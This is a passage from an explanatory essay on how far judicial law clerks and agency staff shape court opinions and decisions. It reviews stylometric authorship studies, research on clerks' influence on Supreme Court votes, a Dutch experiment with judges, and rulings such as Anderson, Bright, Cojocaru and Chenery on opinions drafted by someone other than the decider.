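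This matters because Supreme Court opinions became much longer while the scores were rising. A rough correction is to subtract 1 from V, to remove the part due to chance, and divide the rest by the average length in thousands of words. The last column below applies this correction to Rosenthal and Yoon's figures, though they did not do so themselves.

| Majority opinions by | Average words | V | V minus 1, per 1,000 words |
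|---|---|---|---|
| The Court under Taft, 1921–1930 | 1,851 | 2.59 | 0.86 |
| The Court under Warren, 1953–1969 | 2,766 | 2.92 | 0.69 |
| The Court under Rehnquist, 1986–2005 | 4,384 | 3.56 | 0.58 |
| O'Connor | 4,878 | 3.85 | 0.58 |
| Kennedy | 5,061 | 3.73 | 0.54 |
| Scalia | 4,317 | 3.08 | 0.48 |
| Posner | 2,714 | 2.60 | 0.59 |
| Easterbrook | 2,400 | 2.42 | 0.59 |

With this correction, the historical trend reverses, and the two judges who write for themselves look as variable as O'Connor. But the correction is probably too strong. Odd stretches of wording tend to average out in a long text, so long opinions should differ less from one another than short ones. For example, in the statistical paper, Rosenthal and Yoon left Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* in whole chapters, which are several times longer than 2,000 words. It scored 3.00, the highest of the individual books, but not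 several times as high as the others.

The true scores therefore lie somewhere between the raw and corrected ones, and it is unclear whether the Court's style became more variable at all. Kennedy scores higher than Scalia either way. A better test would cut the opinions into pieces of equal length, as Rosenthal and Yoon did with most of the books.

Correcting for length would hide some of the clerks' influence if clerks are the reason opinions got longer. Rosenthal and Yoon cite work by Ryan Black and James Spriggs, who found that clerks may have contributed to the growth in length but do not appear to have been its main cause.

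### Subject matter, quotations and colleagues

The use of function words in legal writing probably depends somewhat on the subject, though it is supposed to be independent of it. The list of 63 includes "his", "her", "had" and "was", which a writer needs to tell the story of a crime. It also includes "any", "may" and "must", which are common in discussions of what a statute permits or requires. A judge who writes about murder trials one month and tax rules the next could look inconsistent even if she never had a clerk.

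In *Which Judges Write Their Opinions (and Should We Care)?*, a study of appeals judges, Choi and Gulati (2005) point out that comparing two judges' criminal opinions may give a different result from comparing one judge's criminal opinions with the other's administrative ones. Their generic tests of style did not account for subject. They then tried to control for it in tests designed for judicial writing, and with these they could tell their three test judges apart.

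Subject mix could matter a great deal at the Supreme Court because cases are not assigned at random. The Chief Justice, or the most senior Justice in the majority if the Chief dissents, decides who writes the majority opinion. Rosenthal and Yoon note that the four Justices with the highest scores were all considered swing Justices, whose votes often decided close cases. Swing Justices are often assigned the opinion when the Court divides five to four. Losing one vote would then lose the majority, so the author may have to accept wording that another Justice wants. Some of the variety in Kennedy's and O'Connor's opinions could therefore come from other Justices rather than their own clerks.

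Quotations and citations may also cause variation. Rosenthal and Yoon removed headnotes, the summaries that publishers add, but neither of their papers describes removing quotations from statutes, earlier cases or trial testimony. If those quotations were left in, the program counted their words as the Justice's own. The Court also uses the word "at", which is on the list, to cite a particular page of an earlier decision, so an opinion with 200 citations will contain many more uses of "at" than one with 20, whoever wrote it.

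Choi and Gulati used judges' citations to their own earlier opinions as a rough sign of authorship, reasoning that judges who write for themselves are more likely to cite their own work. Rosenthal and Yoon object that clerks may be just as inclined to cite their judge. A clerk who has been reading the judge's old opinions to learn her style will have many of them in mind.

### Tests on drafts from inside chambers

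Researchers can test these methods more directly when they have drafts or know who wrote them. *Ghostwriters on the court?* (Wahlbeck, Spriggs and Sigelman, 2002) found clearer traces of individual clerks in Marshall's drafts than in Powell's. It used the first drafts the two Justices circulated to their colleagues in the term beginning in 1985. Several clerks worked on each of Powell's opinions, and Powell took part as well.

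This is better evidence of clerks' drafting than a high V score, because Wahlbeck and colleagues looked for the styles of individual clerks. But it does not show how much either Justice contributed. Rosenthal and Yoon point out that clerks who work together will blur one another's styles even if their Justice writes nothing. The clearer traces of individual clerks in Marshall's drafts could mean that his clerks worked separately.

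Wahlbeck and colleagues also found that the styles of Marshall's and Powell's clerks were easier to detect in separate opinions, such as dissents, than in majority opinions. This casts doubt on how Rosenthal and Yoon interpret the lower V they found in dissents. V was 2.46 for Scalia's dissents and 3.13 for his majority opinions, and it was lower for Kennedy's and Stevens's dissents too. Rosenthal and Yoon had expected this, on the theory that Justices are more likely to write their dissents alone. Dissents are also shorter, which lowers V. For Stevens, whose dissents were about half as long as his majority opinions, the rough correction for length removes the whole difference.

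Easterbrook made an even more direct test possible. He writes his own opinions, except for one that he lets each clerk draft, usually near the end of the clerk's year. He agreed to tell Bodwin, Rosenthal and Yoon which ones these were, but only after they had made their predictions. For *A Statistical Approach to Judicial Authorship* (2012), they collected about 1,600 opinions issued in his name between 1984 and 2010 and eventually identified 32 that clerks had drafted.

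Bodwin and colleagues ranked the opinions in each year from most to least out of place, using four measures combined. These were function words, words that Easterbrook rarely used, punctuation, and a summary of how often he used the 100 most common words. As a check, they added to each year one opinion by another judge on the same court. That court assigns cases at random, so the added opinions should have covered the same range of subjects as Easterbrook's own.

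A lower percentile means more out of place, and random guessing would have ranked the impostors around the 50th on average. The method ranked them around the 26th, and in eight of the 26 years it ranked the impostor as the most out of place. It ranked the clerks' drafts around the 45th percentile, only slightly better than guessing. That result was statistically significant at the 90 percent level but not at the usual 95 percent.

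Bodwin and colleagues suspected that the method did badly because they had tuned it to find other judges, so they retuned it on the clerks' drafts from half of the years and tested it on the other half. The average rank improved from the 45th percentile to the 40th, but a change that small could easily have been due to chance, and the clerks' drafts were still hard to tell from Easterbrook's own writing.

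These clerks had spent most of a year learning his style, and he edited their drafts heavily. Bodwin and colleagues expect clerks to stand out more in chambers where the judge takes less care. This is plausible, but they could not check it because they had no comparable records of who drafted what for other judges.

The result makes a consistent style weaker evidence that a judge writes alone. A judge could have clerks this skilled draft every opinion and still get a low score. Once the chambers had an established style, she might not need to edit much, because each new clerk could imitate opinions that earlier clerks had written. Such imitation could explain Rehnquist's low score, but so could his detailed instructions or his editing.

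### The number of clerks and the style of the time

In *A Quantitative Analysis of Writing Style on the U.S. Supreme Court* (2016), Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore compared changes in style with the number of clerks each Justice employed. They collected 25,407 decisions from 1792 to 2008, including about 8,000 dissents, and removed the footnotes and unsigned opinions. Like Rosenthal and Yoon, they used function words, but measured how closely a Justice's writing in one year resembled that Justice's writing in all other years.

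One study found that Justices' styles became less consistent from year to year as clerks took on a larger role, while the Court's opinions within any one year became more alike. Clerks could account for both changes. Most clerks come from a few elite law schools, so those working in the same year may write in similar ways. Almost all of them leave after a year, and the next group may write a little differently.

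But much else changed at the Court over the same decades, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of clerks. The number of clerks allowed per Justice rose in steps, for everyone at about the same time, which left no Justices under the old arrangement to compare against. Carlson and colleagues also found that dissents became more common, and that they differ in style from majority opinions even when the same Justice issued both. A Justice who writes one dissent in some years and ten in others will look less consistent for that reason alone.

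Writing conventions also change. Carlson and colleagues found that Justices who served at the same time write more like one another than like Justices from other periods. If everyone's prose shifts gradually, a Justice's style may change over 30 years on the Court without any clerk causing it. They also looked for other causes of the long-term change. Being widely cited did not generally make a past Justice's style more similar to that of the current Court. The differences between Justices appointed by Democratic and Republican presidents appeared to reflect when they served rather than their party.

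If clerks drive the variation, it might change as they gain experience. Rosenthal and Yoon compared opinions from the first half of the Court's term with those from the second half, when the clerks had several months' experience. Kennedy's score rose from 3.68 to 4.25 and Stevens's fell from 4.04 to 3.61, but no Justice's change was statistically significant. Even a clear change would have been hard to interpret, because the score could rise if a Justice trusts experienced clerks with more of the writing, or fall if the clerks learn to imitate the Justice.

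### Why style cannot identify the source of an argument

Style can reveal little about whose reasons an opinion contains. In the contract case, the text is the same in all three endings, so any measurement of its style will be the same too.

Better measurements of style would not show whose reasoning an opinion contains, because researchers chose function words for how little content they carry. If the clerk had replaced the procedural argument with one about the meaning of "days" but kept her usual style, the counts of "the" and "which" might hardly have changed. If a judge dictated every step of an argument and a clerk wrote it up, the opinion would have the clerk's style but the judge's reasoning. The reverse would be true if the judge took an argument from a clerk's memo and rewrote it. Bodwin and colleagues acknowledge that they studied style and not substance. They speculate that clerks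 who learn to write like Easterbrook may also learn to think like him, but they did not test this.

Comparing the content of documents can reveal more about where an argument came from. Carlson and colleagues mention work by the political scientist Pamela Corley and others, who used computers to study how the parties' briefs and lower court decisions influence Supreme Court opinions. A paragraph that closely matches the winning side's brief probably came from it. But the match doesn't show whether the paragraph persuaded the judge to vote for that side or a clerk copied it into the draft after she had voted for some other reason.

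## Whether the people who draft also influence the decision

A clerk who drafts an opinion may also have helped the judge decide the case. If the clerk's memo convinced the judge before the hearing, the draft will probably use the same argument, and the stated reasons may be close to the ones that led to the decision. If the judge made up her mind alone, the clerk has to ask for her reasons or guess at them. Researchers cannot tell from writing style which of these happened, so they have compared clerks' politics with judges' votes.

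Rehnquist worried about clerks' memos on which cases to hear, but he thought clerks had little power over votes. He found it unreasonable to suppose that a Justice would give up his own view of the law because "a stripling clerk just graduated from law school" told him to. Others who worked in chambers disagree. Holvast and Mascini (2020), in *Is the Judge or the Clerk Making the Decision?*, cite a survey by Ward and Weiden in which 24 percent of 123 former Supreme Court clerks said they had sometimes changed their Justice's mind. In another survey, 81 state high court judges estimated that clerks changed their view of the outcome in 10 percent of cases on average. Both surveys depend on memory, and a judge may not notice that a memo's selection of facts has affected her.

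### Clerks who already agree with the judge

American judges choose their own clerks, which makes influence hard to detect. A conservative judge who hires conservative clerks will cast conservative votes even if she never discusses a case with them. Her votes would match the clerks' politics only because she picked people who think as she does.

In *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, Peppers and Zorn (2008) found that Supreme Court Justices tend to hire like-minded clerks. They wrote to about 1,000 people who had clerked at the Court between 1940 and 2004 and asked which party had been closer to their views during the clerkship. Of the 639 who replied, 397 chose the Democrats and 135 chose the Republicans, while most of the rest left the question blank. From the answers naming a party, Peppers and Zorn estimated that a typical clerk had a 51 percent chance of being a Republican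 when working for the most conservative Justice and a 12 percent chance when working for the most liberal.

Stras commented on a draft of the article in *More on the Influence of Law Clerks*. He thought the figure for the most conservative Justice was too low to be right because, in his experience, many of the appeals judges who supply the Court with clerks consider ideology before hiring. He also objected that party is only a rough guide to how liberal or conservative someone is, and wondered whether some conservative clerks had called themselves libertarians. If conservatives avoided the question more often than liberals did, the survey would make the clerks look more Democratic than they were. Peppers and Zorn tested for this kind of bias and found no sign of it, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule it out.

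Peppers and Zorn analysed about 53,000 votes from 1953 to 2005. To separate the clerks' influence from the Justices' own views, they gave each Justice a liberalism score from the start of their tenure. Replacing an all-Republican group of clerks with an all-Democratic one raised the predicted chance of a liberal vote from 39 to 52 percent. Replacing the most conservative Justice with the most liberal raised it from 34 to 62 percent. Peppers and Zorn describe the clerks' effect of 13 points as between one-third and one-half of the Justice's effect of 28 points. In the abstract of their 2006 draft, *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, they put it at roughly one-third.

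These figures probably overstate the clerks' effect. A score fixed at appointment misses a lot about a Justice, and some of what it misses can show up as an effect of the clerks' politics. When Peppers and Zorn instead gave each Justice a separate baseline, based on the Justice's own voting record, they estimated that a change from all-Democratic to all-Republican clerks cut the odds of a liberal vote by 22 percent rather than 40.

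A separate baseline still cannot account for a Justice whose views change. A Justice who becomes more liberal over twenty years will hire more liberal clerks and cast more liberal votes towards the end, and it will look as if the clerks caused the change. Peppers and Zorn knew about this problem and also tried scores for each Justice that can change from year to year. But those scores come from the Justices' votes, so using them to explain the votes is partly circular.

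### Using the hiring calendar

Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019), in *Legal Rasputins?*, found a way to separate clerks' influence from changes in the Justice. Justices usually hire clerks well before the job starts, so the clerks who arrive in a given year reflect what the Justice thought when hiring them, often a year earlier. Bonica and colleagues compared each Justice's votes in one term with the same Justice's votes in the next:

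Change in share of conservative votes = β × (change in clerks' conservatism) + (change in the Justice's own views)

Bonica and colleagues could estimate β, the clerks' effect, only if changes in the clerks were unrelated to changes in the Justice's views over the same period. Early hiring makes this plausible. Suppose a Justice always hires a year ahead. The difference between her 2001 and 2002 clerks then depends on how her views changed between 2000 and 2001, while the difference between her 2001 and 2002 votes depends on how her views changed between 2001 and 2002. If her views shift unpredictably from year to year, those two changes are unrelated. They also allowed for a steady drift in each Justice's views and for anything that affected the whole Court in a particular term.

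They measured clerks' politics by their political donations. A method Bonica had developed earlier places candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative based on how many donors they share, then places donors based on the candidates they support. One unit on the scale is one standard deviation among American donors. Of the 1,599 people who clerked at the Court between 1960 and 2009, 72 percent had donated at some point. Their average score was −0.50, slightly less liberal than Bill Clinton's −0.68.

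When the clerks were one unit more conservative, the Justice's share of conservative votes rose by about 1 percentage point. A simpler analysis, which compared each Justice's terms without using the hiring calendar or allowing for drift, gave 1.7 points. Changes in the Justices may have inflated the simpler estimate, but both estimates are imprecise enough that the difference could be due to chance.

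Bonica and colleagues also compared the term when each Justice had the most liberal clerks with the term when that Justice had the most conservative ones. On average, these two groups of clerks were 1.96 units apart, which corresponds to a difference of about 2 percentage points in the share of conservative votes. Justices voted conservatively about 47 percent of the time, so in a term of 100 cases, a Justice with the more conservative clerks would cast about 49 conservative votes instead of 47. This is about 4 percent more, the same figure as in their draft, *Do Law Clerks Influence Voting on the Supreme Court?* (2016).

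This effect is much smaller than the one Peppers and Zorn reported. The most liberal and most conservative clerks in the donation data were about 3.2 units apart. At this rate, replacing a chambers full of the most liberal clerks with one full of the most conservative would change the vote share by only about 3 points, compared with 13 in the earlier article.

The smaller estimate has more support. If a change in a Justice's views explained that estimate, her votes should also match the politics of clerks who worked for her a year or two earlier or later, since her views would have been similar then. Bonica and colleagues found no statistically significant match with those clerks.

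The hiring dates fit the method less well. Bonica and colleagues contacted a random sample of former clerks, and 62 said when they had received their offers. On average, the offer came ten months before the job began, but many clerks were hired after the previous term had started, when the Justice could already have decided some of its cases. Bonica and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases argued from January onwards, by which time most Justices had chosen the next year's clerks. The estimate stayed at 1 point but became less certain.

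Few clerks had donated before their clerkship, so the scores mostly depend on later donations. A clerk who spent a year defending conservative rulings might have become more conservative, in which case the Justice influenced the clerk. Counting only donations made within five years of the clerkship gave an estimate of 1.2 points, but many of those donations also came afterwards. Bonica and colleagues' better answer is that this influence could explain the result only if working on a set of rulings about 1 percent more conservative moved a clerk's politics by a whole unit. That is far more than other research finds when people move from a liberal city to a conservative one.

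The estimate is probably too low, because leaving out clerks who never donated makes each group's average score less accurate. In one simulation by Bonica and colleagues, a true effect of 2 points would produce the 1 point they observed. Other ways of filling in the missing scores gave estimates between 0.9 and 1.4.

### Persuading the judge or deciding for her

Clerks could affect votes through persuasion, by convincing the Justice of a result, or through delegation. A Justice who delegates leaves the reading and research, or in effect the decision itself, to the clerk, and has trouble checking whether the clerk's politics have influenced the work. Bonica and colleagues reasoned that delegation should matter most in minor cases, where Justices pay least attention, and persuasion in cases that clerks care about and Justices find hard.

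They tested this by comparing types of cases. The table shows how many percentage points a Justice's share of conservative votes changes when the clerks are one unit more conservative.

| Type of case | Effect in these cases | Effect in all other cases |
|---|---|---|
| On the front page of the New York Times | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Rated "major" by Congressional Quarterly | 4.6 | −0.3 |
| Not unanimous | 2.1 | −0.8 |
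| Decided 5–4 or 6–3 | 3.2 | −0.5 |

The effects in the last column are not statistically significant at the usual level. A Justice's most conservative clerks were associated with 17 percent more conservative votes than the same Justice's most liberal clerks in front-page cases, 22 percent more in major cases and 12 percent more in cases that divided the Court more evenly. Clerks' politics also mattered more in free speech and civil rights cases than in cases about economic activity or judicial power. Bonica and colleagues conclude that clerks probably persuade the Justices.

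The results make it hard to believe that Justices hand over their most important cases to clerks, but are weaker evidence about minor ones. Donations can reveal a clerk's influence only when the clerk's politics favour one side. A clerk might have no political preference in a dispute about pension paperwork, and could decide the case entirely without creating any link between donations and votes. Bonica and colleagues addressed a related worry, that minor cases are too easy for anyone to influence, by dropping unanimous decisions, and got similar results. But clerks may also have no political preference in some of the cases that divide the Justices.

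The way they sorted the cases is also a problem, because nobody knows whether a case is close until the Justices have voted. If a clerk persuades a Justice to leave a 7–2 majority, the case becomes 6–3 and moves into the "close" group. Some cases may also reach the front page because of how the Court decided them. The contrast between important and minor cases could therefore partly result from the influence it is supposed to explain.

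A more direct test is whether clerks have more influence on Justices who rely on them more. Bonica and colleagues compared Justices whose clerks write first drafts with those who write their own, and also used Rosenthal and Yoon's variability scores as a measure of reliance. In both comparisons, clerks' estimated influence was greater on Justices who relied on them more, as one would expect if delegation explained that influence, but neither difference was statistically significant.

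Clerks may also affect a vote through the information they give their Justices, without arguing for a result or deciding the case. *How law clerks influence*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of Alabama, presents evidence that they do, and that this information reflects the clerks' own politics and experience. This could happen most in important cases, since a clerk who cares about the result has more reason to choose facts that favour it. The opinion might then report the Justice's reasons accurately, even though those reasons rested on a one-sided account of the case.

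Even when a clerk persuades a Justice openly, the published opinion may not give the reasons that persuaded the Justice. The private argument may be political, as Dangel's memo to Blackmun partly was, while the opinion relies on precedent.

Drafting usually comes too late to change the vote, but there are exceptions. Bonica and colleagues recount that Posner, as a clerk to Brennan, apparently misunderstood his instructions in *Sanders v. United States* (1963) and drafted an opinion reaching the opposite of what the Justices had agreed on. Brennan and the others found the draft convincing enough to change their votes.

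### An experiment with Dutch judges

An experiment can avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning what judges read, as Holvast and Mascini did with administrative law judges in Dutch district courts. The setting also helps, because judicial assistants there work in a pool that serves many judges, and they may stay in that role for their whole career. One assistant usually handles a case from the pre-hearing memo to the draft judgment.

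Holvast and Mascini worked with an experienced judge and an assistant to write a short, realistic case. A mayor had ordered a mother and her three children out of their home because drugs had been found there, and the mother asked the court to suspend the order. Some judges read only the case description, while others also read an assistant's memo that stressed facts in favour of either suspending the eviction or letting it go ahead. Neither memo told the judge what to decide, since assistants rarely do so in practice. The judges then rated how likely they were to suspend the order, from 1 to 10.

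| What the judge read | Average rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Case and memo favouring suspension | 7.0 | 6.1–7.9 |
| Case only | 5.3 | 4.2–6.4 |
| Case and memo favouring eviction | 5.0 | 4.1–6.0 |

The memo favouring suspension clearly affected the judges' ratings. The memo favouring eviction made no statistically significant difference compared with reading the case alone, but with only 63 judges in the analysis, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The version a judge read accounted for 16.7 percent of the variation in the ratings. That figure comes from one invented case, so it does not show what share of Dutch decisions assistants determine.

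Eighty judges completed the wider survey, about 27 percent of those eligible, and men were overrepresented. Judges interested in the subject may have been more willing to take part. The respondents also knew the survey was about assistants, which could have made them resist the memos. On the other hand, they had only a short description to work from, while a judge in a real case can read the whole file. In an earlier study, Holvast found that some Dutch judges occasionally read the file first to avoid bias, but most began with the memo and used it as a guide to the file.

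The experiment tested the memo, not the drafting. The judges' other answers suggest that assistants usually influence a decision before they draft the opinion. When asked about a recent case, 61 percent of the judges said the assistant's contribution to the outcome had been considerable or very considerable, and only one said there had been none. They reported that assistants took part in nearly all deliberations but seldom got a decision changed afterwards. An assistant who has heard the judges deliberate also knows more about their reasons than a clerk who is told only "affirm".

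In *Explaining Judicial Assistants' Influence on Adjudication* (2020), the same two researchers, Mascini and Holvast, looked for conditions that might increase assistants' influence. They found that it depended on how risky judges thought it was to rely on assistants. Time pressure, case complexity and whether a panel heard the case made no detectable difference. If judges gave assistants more say mainly to save work, time pressure should have mattered. This is some evidence that judges don't delegate for that reason, though a small survey could have missed the effect.

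Evidence from American bench memos is more limited. Holvast and Mascini describe a study of 40 of Blackmun's cases, in which he asked 94 of the 230 questions his clerks had suggested for oral argument. His clerks may have steered his attention or learned to predict what he would ask.

### What votes leave out

Clerks also recommend which cases the Court should hear, a choice made before the votes on who wins. Stras, in a separate article that Holvast and Mascini summarise, found that Justices agreed with clerks' recommendations on 98 to 99 percent of requests for review. This is weak evidence of influence, because the Court refuses nearly all requests, and a clerk who recommended refusal every time would agree with it about as often. When the Court did take a case, agreement was 66 to 74 percent.

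Black and Boyd, in *The role of law clerks in the U.S. supreme court's agenda-setting process*, used Blackmun's papers to account for how he was already inclined to vote, and still found that the clerk's memo had an effect. Justices were also less likely to follow a recommendation when the clerk's politics were further from their own, perhaps because they allowed for the writer's bias.

A vote also does not show the ground for the decision. In the contract case, the judge's vote to affirm is the same on either ground, so studying her votes would not reveal that the clerk chose the ground.

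Both American studies also leave out the breadth of the rule. Their database labels each vote liberal or conservative, so an opinion that frees one defendant because of a mistake in a single warrant counts the same as one that forbids a whole type of search. The exact wording, which later courts will quote and apply, is not counted. Bonica and colleagues list the breadth of decisions and the legal analysis in opinions among the questions they leave for others.

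Stoepker (2025), in *Informal collegiate deliberations*, describes how Dutch clerks can affect the law beyond a single case. Judges in the administrative courts consult one another informally about draft decisions and whole lines of case law. Clerks write memos for these discussions and guide them, and Stoepker concludes that the clerks influence both the judges' reasoning and the outcomes. A clerk who helps settle the wording of a general test could affect many later cases without changing who wins the first one.

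Peppers and Zorn regard votes as the part of a Justice's work best protected from clerks, and they argue that any influence there suggests influence everywhere else. This is plausible, but a clerk can influence the vote without influencing the reasoning, or the reverse. A clerk might change a Justice's vote in conversation and then write the opinion from the Justice's detailed outline. Another might never change a vote but choose the legal ground in every case, because the judge gives only the outcome.

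## How courts treat reasons written by someone other than the decider

A losing party can rarely challenge a law clerk's choice of legal ground in court, because the published opinion doesn't show who chose it. Judges have ruled on reasons written by someone else mainly in disputes where the losing side knew, or had grounds to suspect, who the writer was. The writer was sometimes the winning party's lawyer, an agency's staff or another government department. In the largest dispute, over an arbitration award of about $50 billion, it was the tribunal's assistant. These rulings show how carefully deciders must consider reasons written by someone else, and how far courts assume they did so without checking.

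### Judges who copy from one side

American trial judges sometimes announce who has won and then ask the winner's lawyers to write the court's findings. This saves the judge work, but the lawyers have a client to protect and already know the judge agrees with them, so they may claim more than the evidence supports.

The judge in Phyllis Anderson's sex discrimination case took more care than most when using findings drafted by a lawyer. In 1975 Anderson applied to run the recreation programme in Bessemer City, North Carolina. She was the only woman among eight applicants, and the city hired a man. She sued, and after a trial the judge sent out a short memorandum saying that she had won and why. He asked her lawyer to expand it into detailed findings, invited the city to object, and then issued findings that differed considerably from the lawyer's draft.

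The Fourth Circuit, the regional appeals court, reversed. It thought the way the judge had prepared his findings called for close scrutiny. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), a collection of rulings on copied opinions, notes that the same court had repeatedly condemned the practice before. The U.S. Supreme Court restored Anderson's victory in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). It held that the usual standard still applied, under which an appeals court must accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly erroneous. It pointed to the judge's memorandum, the city's chance to respond, and signs that the final findings were his own considered conclusions. But it also said that findings are the court's even when a judge adopts them word for word, which, taken at face value, makes those safeguards optional.

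Nineteen years later, another appeals court, the Third Circuit, set a limit in *Bright v. Westmoreland* (2004). John Bright sued Westmoreland County, Pennsylvania, and others after Charles Koschalk, a man on probation, murdered Bright's daughter Annette. The trial judge told the lawyers at a conference that he planned to dismiss the suit based on an unpublished trial court decision. He asked the defendants for a joint statement of position. They sent him a proposed opinion, and he issued it nearly word for word, according to the Third Circuit's ruling.

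The Third Circuit reversed and sent the case back. *Ouch!*, Kerr's blog post about the ruling, quotes the main passage. The judges wrote that an opinion does more than record findings, because it explains why a judge reached a decision and is "tangible proof to the litigants that the judge actively wrestled with their claims". An opinion that one party wrote doesn't prove this. Read literally, though, the passage would also rule out an opinion that a clerk drafted after hearing only "affirm". A clerk works for the judge and has no client, which removes the worry about bias, but the clerk's draft still doesn't show that the judge wrestled with the claims.

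The trial judge, Arthur Schwab, defended himself in *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, 2004) when the case returned to him. Litigation and Trial's *How Closely Can Judges' Opinions Mirror Filings?* (2008) reproduces his answer. He wrote that many documents judges sign begin as lawyers' work, and he asked why courts across the country accept lawyers' drafts on disk if judges may not use them. He dismissed the suit again with a new explanation, and the Third Circuit affirmed in 2006.

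In Canada, a judge copied on a similar scale, but at least part of his judgment stood. Eric Cojocaru suffered brain damage during his birth at a British Columbia hospital, and after a 30-day trial Justice Joel Groves awarded him and his mother $4 million. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) reports that Groves copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs, or 87 percent, almost word for word from the family's closing submissions without saying so. He wrote 40 himself and mixed his own words with theirs in the other seven. Most of the paragraphs he wrote himself set out undisputed facts, according to Mondaq's *Please Don't Copy This Reasoning*.

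Two of the three judges in the provincial Court of Appeal thought that copying on this scale was itself strong evidence that Groves had not weighed the case independently, and they ordered a new trial. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed. It presumed that judges act with integrity and impartiality. To overcome that presumption, the challenger must show that a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would conclude that the judge did not put her mind to the facts, arguments and issues and decide them impartially and independently. Mondaq lists factors a court should weigh, including the complexity of the case, what the judge copied and how much, and the copied text's role in the reasons as a whole. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote, in a passage that Canadian Lawyer's *Licence to copy?* quotes, that judges are busy and would recast every point in their own prose only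 in an ideal world.

In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that the trial judge, Groves, had considered the case independently, largely because he had rejected some of the family's main arguments. This is good evidence that he thought about those arguments, but weak evidence that he thought about the ones he accepted and copied. The Court then reviewed the copied reasons as if he had written them and found serious errors. It upheld one doctor's liability and rejected the claims against two other doctors, a nurse and the hospital.

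Near-total copying was enough to undo the Pennsylvania ruling, but copying 87 percent was not enough to undo the Canadian one. Groves, the Canadian judge, had listened to 30 days of evidence before he copied anything, whereas Schwab had ruled on the papers and announced his plan before the defendants wrote the text. Apart from the opinion, Bright had little sign that anyone had considered his side.

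### Reasons that come after the decision

An appeals court can affirm a trial court's ruling for a reason the trial court never gave. In the contract case, a higher court that rejected the clerk's procedural point could still affirm on the ground that "days" clearly means calendar days. It would then be relying on the judge's real reason without knowing it was hers.

Government agencies do not get this help. The U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943) concerned the officers, directors and controlling stockholders of a utility company. They had bought some of its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investments, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company because it thought earlier court decisions on the duties of people in positions of trust required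 it to refuse.

The Supreme Court read those decisions differently. The Commission's lawyers then argued that its experience with reorganisations justified the refusal anyway, but the Commission had not given that reason in its order. The Court held that judges must assess an agency's order on the grounds the agency acted on, as shown by the record. Congress had given the policy judgment to the Commission, so neither the judges nor the lawyers could make it on the Commission's behalf.

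The case went back to the Commission, which refused again, this time relying on its experience. The Supreme Court upheld that order in 1947, so after years of litigation the stockholders had the same loss with a different explanation. Judge Henry Friendly of the federal appeals court in New York later studied how courts had applied the rule and concluded that it combined three separate principles, according to the abstract of *Chenery Revisited* (Friendly, 1969).

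Under the Chenery rule, lawyers can draft every word of an agency's order before the commissioners approve it. But *Panel Discusses Merits of Chenery* (Federalist Society, 1999) explains that once somebody challenges the order, government lawyers can defend it only on grounds the agency originally and explicitly relied on. In 2020 the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to an agency head. While Secretary of Homeland Security, Kirstjen Nielsen had written a memo defending her predecessor's decision to end a programme that protected some young immigrants from deportation. The Court refused to consider the memo's new reasons because she had not made a new decision.

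*Chenery unmasked*, a law review article, quotes Patricia Wald, a federal appeals judge, as saying that if she relaxed any of the demands for reasoned decisions, it would be the ban on lawyers' later explanations. The lawyers' explanation may be good enough to win, and everybody may know that the agency would gladly adopt it. In *Chenery* itself, the Commission did adopt its lawyers' explanation, which supports her view. But commissioners have to apply their reasons in later cases too. A lawyer defending one order may offer a theory that would commit them to a policy they don't want, and sending the case back lets them reject it.

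### The Civil Aeronautics Board's opinion writers

An agency can satisfy *Chenery* by publishing reasons with its order, even if its members had no part in writing them. This was apparently routine at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which American airlines could fly which routes. Louis Hector, one of the Board's five members, resigned in September 1959 after two and a half years. Time's *Changes of the Week* (1959) reported that with his resignation he sent President Eisenhower a long memorandum that urged an overhaul of the regulatory agencies.

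*Murmurs in the Administrative State* (Lyon, 1960) summarises and quotes a memorandum on how Board opinions were written. Board members often decided cases from summaries of the hearing examiner's findings, without mastering the full record. Staff then wrote an opinion to fit the result. An attorney listed every point raised in the parties' briefs, and the opinion dealt with each significant one, often with a formula saying that the Board had considered the contention and found that it did not change the conclusion.

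According to the formula, the members had considered a losing airline's argument, but perhaps only the attorney who compiled the list had.

Hector also described how the writers avoided stating general principles, since a day later they might have to defend the opposite result. A stated principle would restrict the next decision, which the writers did not control, so they kept their reasons narrow. Friendly, who had been general counsel of Pan American World Airways before he became a judge, argued in a 1962 lecture that the agencies needed to define their standards better. Randolph (1999), in *Administrative Law and the Legacy of Henry J. Friendly*, recalls from his year as Friendly's clerk that the judge wrote all his own opinions.

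Lyon writes that the Board's writers learned the result the members wanted, but leaves open whether they also learned the members' reasons. A writer who knew the reasons could still have left out any general principle behind them. The evidence therefore shows that the writers made opinions fit results, but does not establish that they didn't know why the members had voted as they did.

Hector wanted a separate court to take over the agencies' cases, so he had a motive to describe the existing system at its worst. The Civil Aeronautics Board (1960) published 99 pages of comments in response. But James Landis, a former chairman of the Board, gave a similar account of the major agencies in a report to President-elect Kennedy (*Landis report*, 1960). He wrote that agency members relied on opinion-writing sections or assistants to draft opinions, so the reasoning behind a decision was "not truly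 their own". One commissioner's workload required a decision every five minutes. Another had testified to making 18,000 decisions in five years.

Landis contrasted the agencies with the courts by asking readers to imagine what constitutional law would look like if clerks had drafted the Justices' opinions for the previous half century and the Court had issued them anonymously. By 1960, Supreme Court clerks were already drafting opinions, but the Justices still put their names on them, so his contrast rested partly on those names.

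### A duty to consider the evidence, and a ban on asking

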